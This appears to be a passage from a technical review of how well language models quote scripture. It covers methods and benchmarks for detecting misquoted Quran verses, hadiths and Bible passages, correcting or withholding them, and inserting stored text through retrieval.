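In general, if a share $p$ of the quotations is wrong, and the checker flags a share $a$ of the wrong ones and a share $b$ of the correct ones, the share of its flags that are right is

$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)}$$

About 30% of the quotations in the *IslamicEval* test were wrong. A good model that quotes mostly famous verses may well get 5% or fewer wrong, so when a checker flags one of that model's quotations, the flag could be much less reliable than the test suggests.

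A checker with fewer false alarms gives more reliable flags when wrong quotations are rare. On the development data, TCE caught 78 of 100 wrong quotations and flagged only 2 of 147 correct ones. At those rates, 96% of its flags would be right if 30% of quotations were wrong, 75% if 5% were wrong, and 37% if 1% were wrong. But two false alarms are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well. It could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 4.8%, so if 5% of quotations were wrong, the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from about 46% to 95%.

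Checking the flagged quotations a second time can remove most of the false alarms. In the 5% column of the table, an independent second check with the same accuracy would confirm about 40 of the 45 real errors and repeat only about 10 of the 95 false alarms, so 81% of the remaining warnings would be correct. Two programs that use the same incomplete list of editions are not independent and will often raise the same false alarms, so the second check should use other editions or a human reader.

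### How strict to be

People disagree about which differences should count as errors. On the strict view, a difference in any mark is an error. ElKoumy and colleagues write that one incorrect diacritic can entirely change the meaning of Quranic or hadith text. *Ansari* (2026), which describes the Islamic chatbot of that name, argues that the wording and attribution of canonical sources matter as much as their gist. A strict rule is also practical because, once people have agreed on the editions and the normalisation, a program can apply it without judging which differences matter.

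On the lenient view, only changes that a reader would notice or care about should count. American libel law is similarly lenient. In 1991 the US Supreme Court ruled that deliberately altering a person's words inside quotation marks is not libel unless it materially changes the meaning, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that nobody can reconstruct a conversation with complete accuracy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Writers Can’t Recklessly Alter Quotes, High Court Says*.

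That reasoning is weak for a printed text, which anyone can copy exactly. The court was also deciding when a writer is liable for an altered quotation, not whether the quotation is accurate. A better argument for leniency is that modern editors supplied much of the punctuation in Bibles and Shakespeare, so a missing comma may not depart from anything the author wrote. Frequent warnings about commas could also lead readers to ignore a warning about a missing "not".

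It makes more sense to ask whether a change affects the meaning than whether a reader would notice it, because readers easily miss small changes that reverse the sense. The strict rule, which counts every difference, seems right for deciding whether a quotation is exact. The lenient rule, which counts only changes in meaning, seems right for deciding whether to interrupt the reader. A checker can record every difference and let each service choose which ones trigger a warning. A Quran app would probably show them all, while a general chatbot might not mention a changed comma.

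### Reporting each kind of error separately

If a checker reports each kind of error separately, readers can apply their own standard. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) had six models answer veterinary questions and support each claim with excerpts from supplied articles. A program counted the exact matches, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sorted the remaining excerpts into formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. The table is calculated from their figures.

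| Model | Exact | Differences only in formatting, ellipses or line reference | Faithful paraphrase | Fabricated, at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 84.4% | 9.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 16.3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4% | 19.6% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5% | 20.6% | 23.4% | 14.5% |

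A strict count would call about 20% of GPT-5.4's excerpts wrong, but fewer than 1% were fabricated. Qwen3.5 had more exact matches than GPT-5.4 and also more fabrications, so the better model depends on which error matters more. (These models had the articles in front of them, so the figures measure copying rather than memory.)

Kartáč and colleagues labelled 100 of the unmatched excerpts by hand, and Gemini's labels agreed with theirs on 89, including 16 of the 19 fabrications. Their fabrication class also includes excerpts with only one invented part. A scripture checker would need to separate those from verses that are entirely invented.

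Other fields have the same problem with broad labels. Ziani points out that a single "hallucinated" label does not distinguish a completely invented answer from one with one wrong date. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people often use the word both for real papers with wrong attributions and for plausible inventions.

Separate classes also help whoever has to fix the errors. A wrong verse number needs the correct number, an altered verse needs the original text, and an invented hadith has no original to restore. A combined score does not show which of these a checker misses. Al Adel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study error categories in depth, so we cannot tell from BurhanAI's 88.60% whether its mistakes involved single letters or whole inventions.

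A useful report would give the number of quotations in each of these classes:

- exact
- different only in spelling or punctuation
- altered with the sense kept
- altered with the sense changed
- paraphrased but presented as exact
- correctly worded but wrongly attributed
- fabricated, where the source is a closed text
- no source found, where it is not
- not checked, because the edition was unavailable

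Rare classes need large samples. If 1% of a model's quotations reverse the meaning of a verse, a test of 100 quotations has about a 37% chance of containing none of them.

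## Using language models to check quotations from memory

The simplest way to check a quotation is to ask a language model whether it is right, without giving the model the source text. This needs no stored editions, licences or search software, and it has some chance of working because recognising a verse is easier than reciting it. But the checker can rely only on its own memory of the text, which may be as patchy as that of the model that wrote the quotation.

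### Three kinds of test

Researchers have tested this ability with three kinds of material.

| Test material | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine verses with wrong references | The model can tell where a verse belongs | Whether it would notice a changed word or an invented verse |
| Genuine quotations with one or more words edited | The model notices the kinds of change the researchers made | Whether chatbots make the same kinds of change |
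| A model's own answers, labelled by experts | The model notices errors that a model really made | How many of those errors were in quotations |

Planted errors are easy to produce, and their labels are certain because the researcher made the errors. But *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) argues that artificial errors inevitably differ from those in real conversations. Planted errors in quotations are probably easier to catch, because a word that a researcher swaps into a verse may sound odd. When a model misquotes a verse, it writes a wrong word to which it assigned a high probability, and a second model checking the quotation may do the same.

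### Genuine verses with wrong references

People often share Quran verses as posters and screenshots. *Visual Sanad* (Abtahi, Shahid and Maksud, 2026) tests whether models that accept images can tell when the reference on such an image is wrong. It pairs each of 100 verses from the Saheeh International translation with its true reference and three false ones, which point to a nearby verse in the same surah, a more distant verse in that surah, and a verse from another surah that shares some of its words.

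They then made images of each pair in six styles. One was plain text, one had a patterned background, and the other four added a header, either "Verified Qur'anic Citation" or "Verified Citation Record", with or without the pattern. Of the 2,400 images, 1,800 had a false reference.

The models had to answer "valid", "invalid" or "abstain". A second version of the prompt included a warning not to treat decoration, religious-looking borders or verification headers as evidence. The table lists the error rates under both prompts, first for the four OpenAI models and then for eight models with downloadable weights.

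| Model | False references accepted | True references rejected | False accepted, with warning | True rejected, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.7% | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 14.9% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.9% | 0.3% | 14.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 52.2% | 35.7% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 81.6% | 10.8% | 48.1% | 42.8% |
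| Qwen3-VL-8B | 83.4% | 13.3% | 80.8% | 15.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 92.7% | 2.2% | 91.9% | 2.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 94.0% | 5.3% | 89.9% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.3% | 2.8% | 92.9% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.0% | 1.5% | 96.0% | 2.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 99.2% | 0.3% | 96.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the open models called nearly everything valid and hardly ever abstained. They could read the images, since every model copied the displayed reference correctly at least 99.8% of the time. MiniCPM-V gave the wrong verdict on about three quarters of the images and reported high confidence in nearly all of those verdicts.

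GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 made more informative mistakes. GPT-4o accepted only 2.8% of incorrect references to a distant verse in the same surah, but 17.7% of those to a nearby verse and 24.2% of those to a similarly worded verse elsewhere. It could evidently locate a verse approximately but was less reliable on the exact number. A checker like this would catch most incorrect references to distant verses but miss a fair share of those to nearby or similarly worded ones.

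The rate at which false references were accepted depended more on the model than on the decoration and headers, which did not always raise it. GPT-4o accepted 13.0% of the false references in plain images and 17.3% in images with both the pattern and the neutral header. For InternVL3.5-38B, either header without the pattern raised the rate from 68.7% to 89.3%. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the Islamic header lowered the rate from 51.3% to 34.0%, but the pattern alone raised it to 66.3%.

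The warning mostly made InternVL3.5-38B say "invalid" more often, so the drop in false acceptances alone overstates the benefit. The model's false acceptance rate fell from 82% to 48%, but its rate of rejecting true references rose from 11% to 43%. Abtahi and colleagues measure *discrimination*, which is 100 minus the two error rates, and it rose only from 7.6 to 9.1.

(The figures for GPT-5.6 Terra need some caution. Its acceptance rates are identical under both prompts in all six styles, yet Abtahi and colleagues also report that 51 images changed verdict in each direction. Both could be true, but a copying error seems more likely.)

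GPT-5.5's impressive result shows that a strong model can do this task from memory. The 1,800 images contain only 300 different false pairs, so making no mistakes is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1% on similar material. The larger limitation is that every quotation in the test was genuine. The prompt described an invalid item as a Quranic quotation from some other verse. A model could score perfectly here and still overlook a changed word, because a slightly altered verse is just as easy to trace to its source.

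### Genuine quotations with edited words

Ziani planted wording errors in the training data for the system that mistook Shuayb's prayer for Hud's. He took 5,000 answers from the fatwa site IslamQA and substituted, deleted or inserted one or more words in the verses and hadiths they quoted, leaving the rest of each answer fluent. These answers make up about one in nine of the 43,400 examples he used to train Google's Gemma 4 12B to detect errors. Most of the other examples are questions about Islamic law, inheritance and culture, paired with right or wrong answers.

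The system reached a macro-F1 of 0.928, but that score is for Islamic question answering in general. The 600 test answers contain wrong names, dates, rulings and attributions as well as wrong quotations, and Ziani gives no separate score for quotations. The system was 93.5% accurate, so it made 39 mistakes. If 30 of the answers had an altered quotation as their only fault, the system could have missed all 30 and still scored this well.

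The general score is also open to some doubt. The training data include 600 examples from a dataset called HalluTruthQA, and the test set consists of 600 examples from the same dataset. Ziani does not say whether the two sets differ. If they overlap, the score partly measures how well the system memorized answers from its training.

*Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic models, comes closer to testing wording alone, and it uses real errors instead of planted ones. It tested several language models on the quotations from *IslamicEval 2025* without training them on the competition's examples. The models had to label each quotation as a verse or a hadith, and as correct or incorrect. The largest Jais 2 model scored 81.4%, about the same as the best multilingual models in the comparison. If it worked from memory, as models usually do in such tests, it did worse than the competition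 systems that were given retrieved text, which scored 86% to 90%, but better than the 70% it would have scored by calling every quotation correct.

### A model's own answers

The errors in HalluTruthQA come from real model output. Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) built the enlarged version, *HalluTruthQA-4K*, by having Fanar-1-9B answer 4,000 Arabic questions, a quarter of them about Islam. Experts marked an answer as hallucinated if anything in it was wrong, so one false quotation was enough to fail an otherwise correct answer. Of the 1,000 answers about Islam, 497 failed.

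Asked which surah has two places where the reader should prostrate, Fanar correctly named al-Hajj and verse 18 but gave the second place as verse 29 instead of 77. The experts marked only "29" as the error. Independent reviewers agreed closely with the experts on which answers contained an error (a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement) and fairly closely on where the error was.

These labels are good evidence of factual errors but weaker evidence of misquotation. In the answers about Islam, 61% of the marked errors involved wrong or missing support for a claim, which includes wrong verse numbers and sources but also unsupported statements. The guidelines treat an incorrect quotation as an error but accept different wording that keeps the meaning, and they do not specify which rule applies to a verse reworded inside quotation marks. A checker trained on these labels might learn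 to accept such a verse.

### Noticing an error without knowing the right text

*Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on this data that is close to a pure test of memory, because entrants could not use retrieval or web search. Their models could have at most 13 billion parameters. In the Islamic part, a system first judged whether Fanar's answer contained an error and then picked the correct answer from six similar options. It got credit for the second step only if both its judgment and its choice were right. The final score averages the second-step score with the macro-F1 for detecting errors.

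The organisers ran a "blind" version of the first step, in which the system received only the question and Fanar's answer, and an "assisted" version, in which it also received the six options.

| System | Assisted | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Anhnamxtanh | 88.2% | 85.9% |
| Hashtag AI | 81.2% | 82.6% |
| DzairVerse | 78.8% | 75.8% |
| IslamicAI | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| HelsinkiTeam | 72.0% | 66.6% |
| ShadowDz | 71.5% | 62.2% |
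| Fanar judging its own answers | 66.2% | 62.8% |

Five of the six systems did better when the test showed them the correct answer, even among five wrong ones. So they missed some errors because they had not recalled the correct answer. The test had only 200 questions, so small differences between systems mean little.

Noticing an error, finding it and correcting it are also separate skills. *HalluTruthQA* (2026), which describes the original 2,400 questions, tested four open models without special training. The best scores were 0.880 for detecting a faulty answer and 0.852 for choosing the correct answer, but only 0.516 for marking the faulty words. A model that detects an error in an answer with three quotations may be unable to identify which quotation is wrong.

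Ziani gives an example of a system that detected an error but failed to correct it. Asked which of the Prophet's companions died last, Fanar named Anas ibn Malik, while the reference answer is Abu al-Tufayl. Ziani's system correctly rejected Fanar's answer, then chose the option that named Anas. A system checking a misquoted verse could similarly flag the quotation and then "correct" it to the same wrong words. Without options to choose from, it would have to recite the verse itself, which is harder.

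The winning entry asked the model in one role which option was true and in another which option Fanar's answer matched, and reported an error if the two differed. Detection therefore depended on the model knowing the answer. A quotation checker could similarly have the model recite the cited verse before it sees the quotation, then have a program compare the two texts. People could then at least inspect the model's version of the verse, although it might be wrong.

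Another part of the competition, on Arabic questions from many fields, gives a reason for caution about scores from familiar data. It scored systems by *AUC*, the probability that a system rates a randomly chosen faulty answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. The system that did best on the new test questions scored 0.77 on them, compared with 0.94 on the development data. Researchers had selected all the test questions because models tend to get them wrong.

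### When the checker shares the writer's mistakes

Different companies train their models on many of the same web pages. If those pages usually misquote Isaiah as saying that the lion lies down with the lamb, one model may repeat the error and a second may accept it for the same reason. The second model's agreement is then weak evidence that the quotation is accurate.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when one model judged another's answers to general test questions, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers itself. As a result, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company or model family.

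A judge from another company helps less than one might hope. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. If two judges each have an error rate $e$ and their errors have a correlation $\rho$, the chance that both are wrong about the same item is

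$$e^2+\rho\,e(1-e)$$

With an error rate of 10%, that is 1% for independent judges and 2.9% at a correlation of 0.21.

A weak model is probably a poor choice for checking its own work. *IslamicLegalBench* (2026) included 51 questions about Islamic law that each rested on a false premise. Models that accepted more of these premises also did worse on the benchmark overall, with a correlation of −0.87.

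None of these three studies tested quotations. The closest evidence on religious material comes from Fanar judging its own answers, and it is contradictory. Ziani lists a macro-F1 of 0.904 for Fanar on the Islamic questions, compared with 0.864 for the best unrelated model without special training. If sharing the writer's mistakes made a model a worse judge, Fanar should have scored lower. But in the competition, Fanar came last at the same kind of task. The questions and scoring rules differed, but probably not by enough to explain so large a gap. No one seems to have published a direct test, which would have one model write quotations and then compare how many of the errors that model and an unrelated one miss.

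### Looking the verse up

An alternative is to give the checker access to the text, as Mushtaq and colleagues did in their 2025 evaluation of Islamic essays. Their checker, o3, fetched the cited verses from a Quran service, so it did not have to recall their wording. A human reviewer went over its output and saw no need for changes.

Looking up the text does not guarantee a strict comparison, though. The service supplied the text, but o3 judged whether the quotation matched it, and it accepted a loose match for the verse on compulsion. The study also did not test o3 from memory, so its results do not show how much the lookups helped.

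Results from Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that retrieval can help a great deal with some questions and not at all with others. Fanar picked the right verse for a given number 39.9% of the time, while Fanar-Sadiq, a related system that retrieves Islamic texts, did so 93.2% of the time. Fanar-Sadiq also restored the missing word of a hadith more often (97.6% against 79.9%), but it was no better at naming the collection that a hadith came from (62.8% against 62.3%). The two systems may also differ in ways other than retrieval.

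The clearest comparison of checking from memory and checking with database lookups on the same items comes from academic references. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether models could tell real references from false ones. From memory, GPT-5.1 caught 84% of the false references but also flagged 41% of the genuine ones. With up to five database lookups per reference, it caught 97% of the false references and flagged 48% of the genuine ones. The model tended to treat a single failed search as proof that a reference was false.

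Another setup avoided most of those false alarms by having a rule-based program search the databases first and pass only the undecided cases to GPT-5.1. It caught 97% of the false references and flagged 4% of the genuine ones. Kim and colleagues regard this as the best result one could expect, because they developed the program alongside the test. A scripture checker is likely to raise the same false alarms with hadiths, but fewer with the Quran, which it can search completely.

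A model checking quotations from memory may also wrongly reject wording newer than its training data, an error that checking against an up-to-date stored text avoids. Most of the models that Kim and colleagues tested were too likely to flag papers published after the models' training data ended. Similarly, a model trained before the 2025 revision of the English Standard Version could reject an accurate quotation of that edition's John 1:18.

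Cameron used language models to find biblical echoes in Cormac McCarthy's novels but did not rely on them for the Bible's wording. He checked the King James quotations in his findings by searching the full text of that translation for four-word fragments of each. This method catches an invented verse but can miss a single altered word, because the rest of the quotation may still contain many genuine fragments.

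## Correcting, withholding or retrieving a quotation

A system that finds a faulty quotation can replace it with the passage the model was probably quoting, or omit the quotation. It can also prevent many faults by taking its quotations from a stored text.

### Restoring the intended passage

If a model cites John 3:16 in the New International Version but writes "one and only begotten Son", software can easily correct the quotation. The wording and the reference identify the same verse, so the software can replace the whole quotation with the stored text. This is safer than asking the model to rewrite the verse, because the model could repeat its mistake.

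To correct a badly garbled quotation, software has to infer which passage, if any, it comes from. Subtask 1C of *IslamicEval 2025* tested this on quotations that specialists had marked as incorrect. For each, a program had to either return the complete verse or hadith, or declare that no valid correction existed. Mubarak and colleagues removed a few default vowel marks, then gave credit only for an exact match. If the faulty quotation covered two verses, the correction had to cover two as well.

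HUMAIN, built by Omayrah and colleagues, scored 68.18%, and BurhanAI, built by Al Adel and colleagues, scored 66.56%. A baseline that labelled every error uncorrectable would have scored 67.52%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 308 quotations, of which HUMAIN got 210 right, BurhanAI 205 and the baseline about 208.

The near-tie does not mean that the two systems did nothing. Let $U$ be the number of quotations with no valid correction, $r$ the number of passages a system restores correctly, and $f$ the number of uncorrectable quotations for which it supplies a passage anyway. The system's total is then

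$$U-f+r$$

The do-nothing program gets $U$ right, so the gap between a system and that program is $r-f$, the system's correct restorations minus its false replacements. The table gives this gap for every published version of the two systems.

| System | Score | Right, of 308 | Restorations minus false replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN, final version | 68.18% | 210 | +2 |
| Declaring everything uncorrectable | 67.52% | 208 | 0 |
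| BurhanAI, layered search | 66.56% | 205 | −3 |
| HUMAIN, exact search and character similarity | 65.91% | 203 | −5 |
| BurhanAI, GPT-5 with search tools | 61.04% | 188 | −20 |
| HUMAIN, character similarity only | 57.48% | 177 | −31 |

HUMAIN may have restored 60 passages and made 58 false replacements, or restored two and made none. These cases would be very different for readers, but neither team published separate counts of restorations and false replacements.

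The weakest version of HUMAIN accepted a passage as the correction if it was at least 70% similar to a claimed verse or 65% similar to a claimed hadith. Omayrah and colleagues then raised these thresholds and added a search for exact matches, which removed most of the deficit. The final version also has a *reranker*, a neural network that scores how well each candidate matches the quotation in meaning. With the reranker and a slightly higher threshold for hadiths, the score on the development data rose from 60% to 73%, but the score on the test data, which contained new quotations, rose only from 66% to 68%.

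More computation did not help BurhanAI. Al Adel and colleagues gave GPT-5 the Quran and hadith collections as text files and a tool for running its own searches, but GPT-5 did worse than their layered search. A current model might do better, but part of the task is deciding when to give up, and a model that searches more may only find more passages that look plausible.

Both systems scored higher on hadiths than on verses, which reverses the usual pattern. HUMAIN scored 75.74% on hadiths and 62.21% on verses, and BurhanAI scored 67.65% and 65.70%. Hadiths are probably no easier to restore than verses. If the models invented hadiths more often than verses, a larger share of the hadiths had no correction, and a system could get those right by offering none. Mubarak and colleagues do not report how a program that never offers a correction would score on each text, and those scores could reverse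 the comparison. If 106 of the 136 hadiths and 102 of the 172 verses had no correction, HUMAIN would have got three fewer hadiths right than that program and five more verses.

### When the correction misleads

Replacing an invented quotation with a real one that does not fit the context can be worse than leaving the invention in place. For example, a chatbot might console a grieving user with an invented verse, "God giveth no man a burden greater than he can bear". The nearest real passage is 1 Corinthians 10:13, so a corrector might insert that verse with its proper reference. But the verse is about temptation and does not support what the chatbot told the user. A user who looked up the invented verse would find nothing and become suspicious, whereas looking up the replacement would confirm the quotation.

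Some of the corrections in the competition's answer key are doubtful. In one example from Omayrah and colleagues, a model produced a partly nonsensical verse that shares little with any real one beyond the words for "when" and "ill". The annotators still corrected it to Quran 26:80, in which Abraham says that God heals him when he is ill. A program that declared the verse uncorrectable would have lost a point, though that was arguably the better decision.

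HUMAIN compares only the quotation with the stored texts, and Omayrah and colleagues recommend that future systems also consider the surrounding discussion. A cautious corrector could change a quotation only if its wording and cited reference lead to the same passage. A person or a language model could then check whether the real verse supports the sentence it was meant to support. If it does not, the corrector must remove that sentence too.

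### Withholding doubtful quotations

Every system in the competition had to give an answer for every quotation. Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (2026), add the option of giving none. Their method works with existing models and needs no retraining:

1. Collect seven outputs for the same faulty quotation, some from publicly released results and others from new runs of models from different families.
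2. Compute a score for how much the outputs disagree with the majority.
3. Withhold the answer if the disagreement is above a threshold.
4. Choose that threshold in advance on labelled quotations, using a 60/40 split of the data for calibration.

If $m$ of the seven outputs give the most common answer, a simple disagreement score is $1-m/7$. It is 0 when all seven agree and about 0.29 when five do.

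The fourth step has to guard against luck, because a threshold can do well on a small sample by chance. Rushdi and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on the error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound, instead of the error rate they observe. If the system answers $n$ calibration quotations and gets $k$ wrong, the bound is the error rate $p$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta$$

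where $\delta$ is a small probability, such as 5%. If the true error rate were above $p$, a result as good as the observed one would have a probability below $\delta$. For example, six errors in 100 answers give an observed rate of 6% but a bound of 11.5%.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will look good by chance, so the method also makes a *union-bound* adjustment, which in its simplest form divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds tried. With ten thresholds, the bound in the example rises to about 15%.

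On the development data for subtask 1C, once the method withheld 14% of its answers, it scored higher than the competition result that Rushdi and colleagues use as a reference. When it withheld 44%, it was right on 94% of the rest. Out of 100 faulty quotations, it would withhold an answer on 44, handle about 53 correctly and get about three wrong. Some of those 53 would be correct verdicts that no correction exists, so the method may have restored fewer than 94% of the passages it answered on.

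These results are promising, but the evidence is only moderately strong. The test labels are not public, so Rushdi and colleagues could not compare their method with the competition systems on the same test quotations. The development data may be easier than the test data, since HUMAIN's final version scored 73% on the first and 68% on the second. The development data also come from only 50 chatbot answers, and the calibration split leaves even fewer for choosing the threshold. The seven models may share some mistakes, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

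The 44% withholding rate applies only to quotations that a checker has already found to be faulty. If 5% of a chatbot's quotations are faulty and the checker finds them all, the method would withhold about 2% of all its quotations.

The chatbot can still answer the user's question without the quotation. If it has found the passage but cannot confirm the wording, it can paraphrase the passage and give the reference. If it has found no passage, it should remove both the quotation marks and the attribution, or tell the user that it could not find a source. Even without quotation marks, "the Bible teaches that..." would attribute an invented idea to the Bible.

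### Retrieving the text but letting the model retype it

Mubarak and colleagues conclude from the low correction scores that developers should prevent false quotations while the model is writing, for example through retrieval. Their data partly support this. Two of the six systems that produced the competition's answers used the Fanar team's adaptation of Gemma 2, one with retrieval and one without.

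| | From memory | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered, of 251 | 251 | 246 |
| Average length of an answer | 153 words | 742 words |
| Verses quoted | 548 | 1,634 |
| Verses correct | 65.33% | 82.01% |
| Hadiths quoted | 372 | 467 |
| Hadiths correct | 38.17% | 63.17% |
| Faulty quotations per answer | 1.7 | 1.9 |

Retrieval made each quotation much more likely to be correct, so copying a single verse from an answer became safer. But the answers became almost five times as long and contained many more quotations, so someone who read a whole answer saw slightly more faulty ones on average than before.

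The difference in length also complicates the comparison, because incomplete verses count as errors and a model that quotes more material has more opportunities to lose points by shortening it. Even with retrieval, this model quoted verses less accurately than ALLaM-7B, which got 84% of its verses right from memory.

A model can still misquote a text when it uses retrieval. The search may miss the relevant passage, leaving the model to quote from memory. The model may also add a verse that the search did not return. Even with the right passage in its input, the model generates the quotation token by token, so it can drop a clause, join two verses or substitute a more familiar wording. In the veterinary test by Kartáč and colleagues, all six models failed to copy some excerpts exactly, even with the articles in their input.

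### Inserting the stored words

A model can write a reference in a fixed format, such as "Quran 2:255", in place of the verse. A program then looks up the verse in a stored edition and inserts the text into the answer. The model can't change the wording because it doesn't generate the verse.

This design also catches references that don't exist. The lookup would have failed, for example, for GPT-4o's invented verse 72 of surah al-Nur.

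The gain from inserting stored text depends on how often the model picks the right passage. If a system picks the right verse 95% of the time and retypes it exactly 90% of the time, the user gets the right verse in the right words about 86% of the time. Inserting the stored text raises that to 95%. In the other 5% of cases, the user still gets the wrong verse, quoted accurately.

A small model that gives references from memory could do much worse. ALLaM-7B, for example, quoted verses of its own choosing fairly well but usually picked the wrong verse when given a number. If software inserted text based on such a model's references, many answers might contain the wrong verse. The reference should therefore come from a search where possible. A system could also have the model give the verse's opening words, and insert nothing if they clearly belong to another verse.

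### Services that quote from a database

The Fanar team has built a public service for questions about Islam that partly works this way. *Fanar 2.0* (2026) describes how the team replaced its earlier single retrieval pipeline with one that sends each question to one of nine specialised handlers. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) explains the handlers in detail.

If a user asks for a particular verse, the program reads the surah and verse number from the request and returns the stored text verbatim. For a complete surah, it fetches all the verses from a database in order. If it cannot identify the verse, it looks up the surah instead.

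The handler for supplications (short prayers for particular occasions) separates choosing from quoting even more clearly. A search by meaning finds up to five occasions that resemble the user's request. A language model receives these as a numbered list and returns only the numbers of the relevant ones. Software then returns the stored records, each with the Arabic text, an English translation and a source such as *Sahih al-Bukhari* 6306. Because the text comes from these records, the model cannot alter it, though it can still pick the wrong prayer.

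For questions about Islamic law, the model can call the verse lookup while it writes its answer. The lookup provides the exact wording, but the model may still make copying errors if it then writes out the verse itself.

The system works only if each question is sent to the right handler. The program that routes the questions chose correctly for 90.1% of about 700 real questions, about the same as GPT-5 (89.3%) and Gemini (89.7%). Fewer than 5% of those questions asked for Quran text, so the overall accuracy is weak evidence of how reliably such requests reach the verse lookup. Abbas and colleagues list better checking of hadith quotations as future work.

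People have used the service about 1.9 million times in less than a year, and users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated. Those ratings do not show how accurate the quotations were, because few users would notice a small error. On *IslamicFaithQA*, a set of 3,810 questions with short factual answers, Fanar-Sadiq scored 65.4% and Fanar-2-27B, a model without the specialised handlers, scored 48.2%. These scores do not measure quotation accuracy either, because GPT-4.1 graded whether each answer was correct, not whether any verse in it was exact.

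Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues (2026) introduced that benchmark in *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering*. They also built a system in which the model can repeatedly call tools to look up and verify individual verses. Abbas and colleagues report that this produced significantly fewer false statements than a single round of retrieval.

In *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026) measured exact wording more directly by asking models to produce Quran verses and counting exact matches. Most small open models got fewer than 1% right, and the best commercial model got 69%. Small models that could query a database of verses reached more than 95% accuracy. The team calls this result preliminary, but so large an improvement is hard to explain without the database.

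The Bible app YouVersion uses AI to find passages but not to write them. According to *Verfälscht ChatGPT die Bibel?*, a search for comfort in grief returns more suitable passages than a keyword search would, and the answer is the Bible text itself. YouVersion built a prototype chatbot several years ago but did not release it because the team was not convinced it was reliable. YouVersion's head, Bobby Gruenewald, also worries that users would treat a chatbot inside a Bible app as a spiritual authority. He told Christian Daily International that YouVersion would adopt AI more fully only if it were confident it could do so safely and accurately, Christian Today reported.

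This choice almost completely prevents a model from misquoting, but it leaves the reader to work out how the passage applies. That is no loss for many users, though a person who asks why two Gospels differ needs an explanation, which a list of verses does not provide.

Other developers can now use the same stored texts. YouVersion offers them a free Bible reader to embed in Scripture-based apps and websites, with 1,487 Bibles from 36 publishers in 1,283 languages, according to a press release from the company. For Jewish texts, the free online library Sefaria lets other programs retrieve a passage by its reference, in the stored Hebrew or in translation. A chatbot could insert quotations from either service if the terms of use allow it.

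### Faults that stored text does not prevent

The most obvious remaining fault is inserting the wrong passage. If a model should cite John 11:35, "Jesus wept", but writes 11:36, the software will insert "Then said the Jews, Behold how he loved him!" The quotation matches its reference, so a checker that compares them with the edition will not find an error. Only a reader, or a model that compares the verse with the surrounding claim, can detect the mistake.

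Inserting the wrong edition can make an answer contradict itself. A chatbot might explain why the King James Version uses "charity" in 1 Corinthians 13, while the software inserts the New International Version, which has "love". The model should name the edition along with the reference, and the software should display that name next to the text. The edition also matters for references to the Psalms, because their numbering differs between editions.

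The stored file can also contain errors. A language model may misquote a verse in one answer and get it right in the next, but a typing error in the file will appear every time someone asks for that verse. Such an error is easy to fix, though, because correcting the file once corrects every later answer.

Licensing limits which editions a service can insert. YouVersion says securing Bible licences is one of the two main barriers for ministries that want to include scripture in their products, and that negotiations and development together can cost millions of dollars. A service without a licence for the translation a user wants can offer a clearly labelled older one or link to the publisher's site. Asking the model to recite the modern translation from memory would again risk fabricated or altered wording.

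Accurate words can also mislead if the quotation stops too early. Quran 107:4 reads "So woe to those who pray" in the Saheeh International translation, and the next verse limits this to people who are heedless of their prayer. Requiring the software to insert whole verses would not help, because 107:4 is a whole verse. Editors could mark such verses in the database so that the software always shows them with the verses around them, but they would have to do this by hand for each text and would still miss some ways a writer can take a verse out of context.
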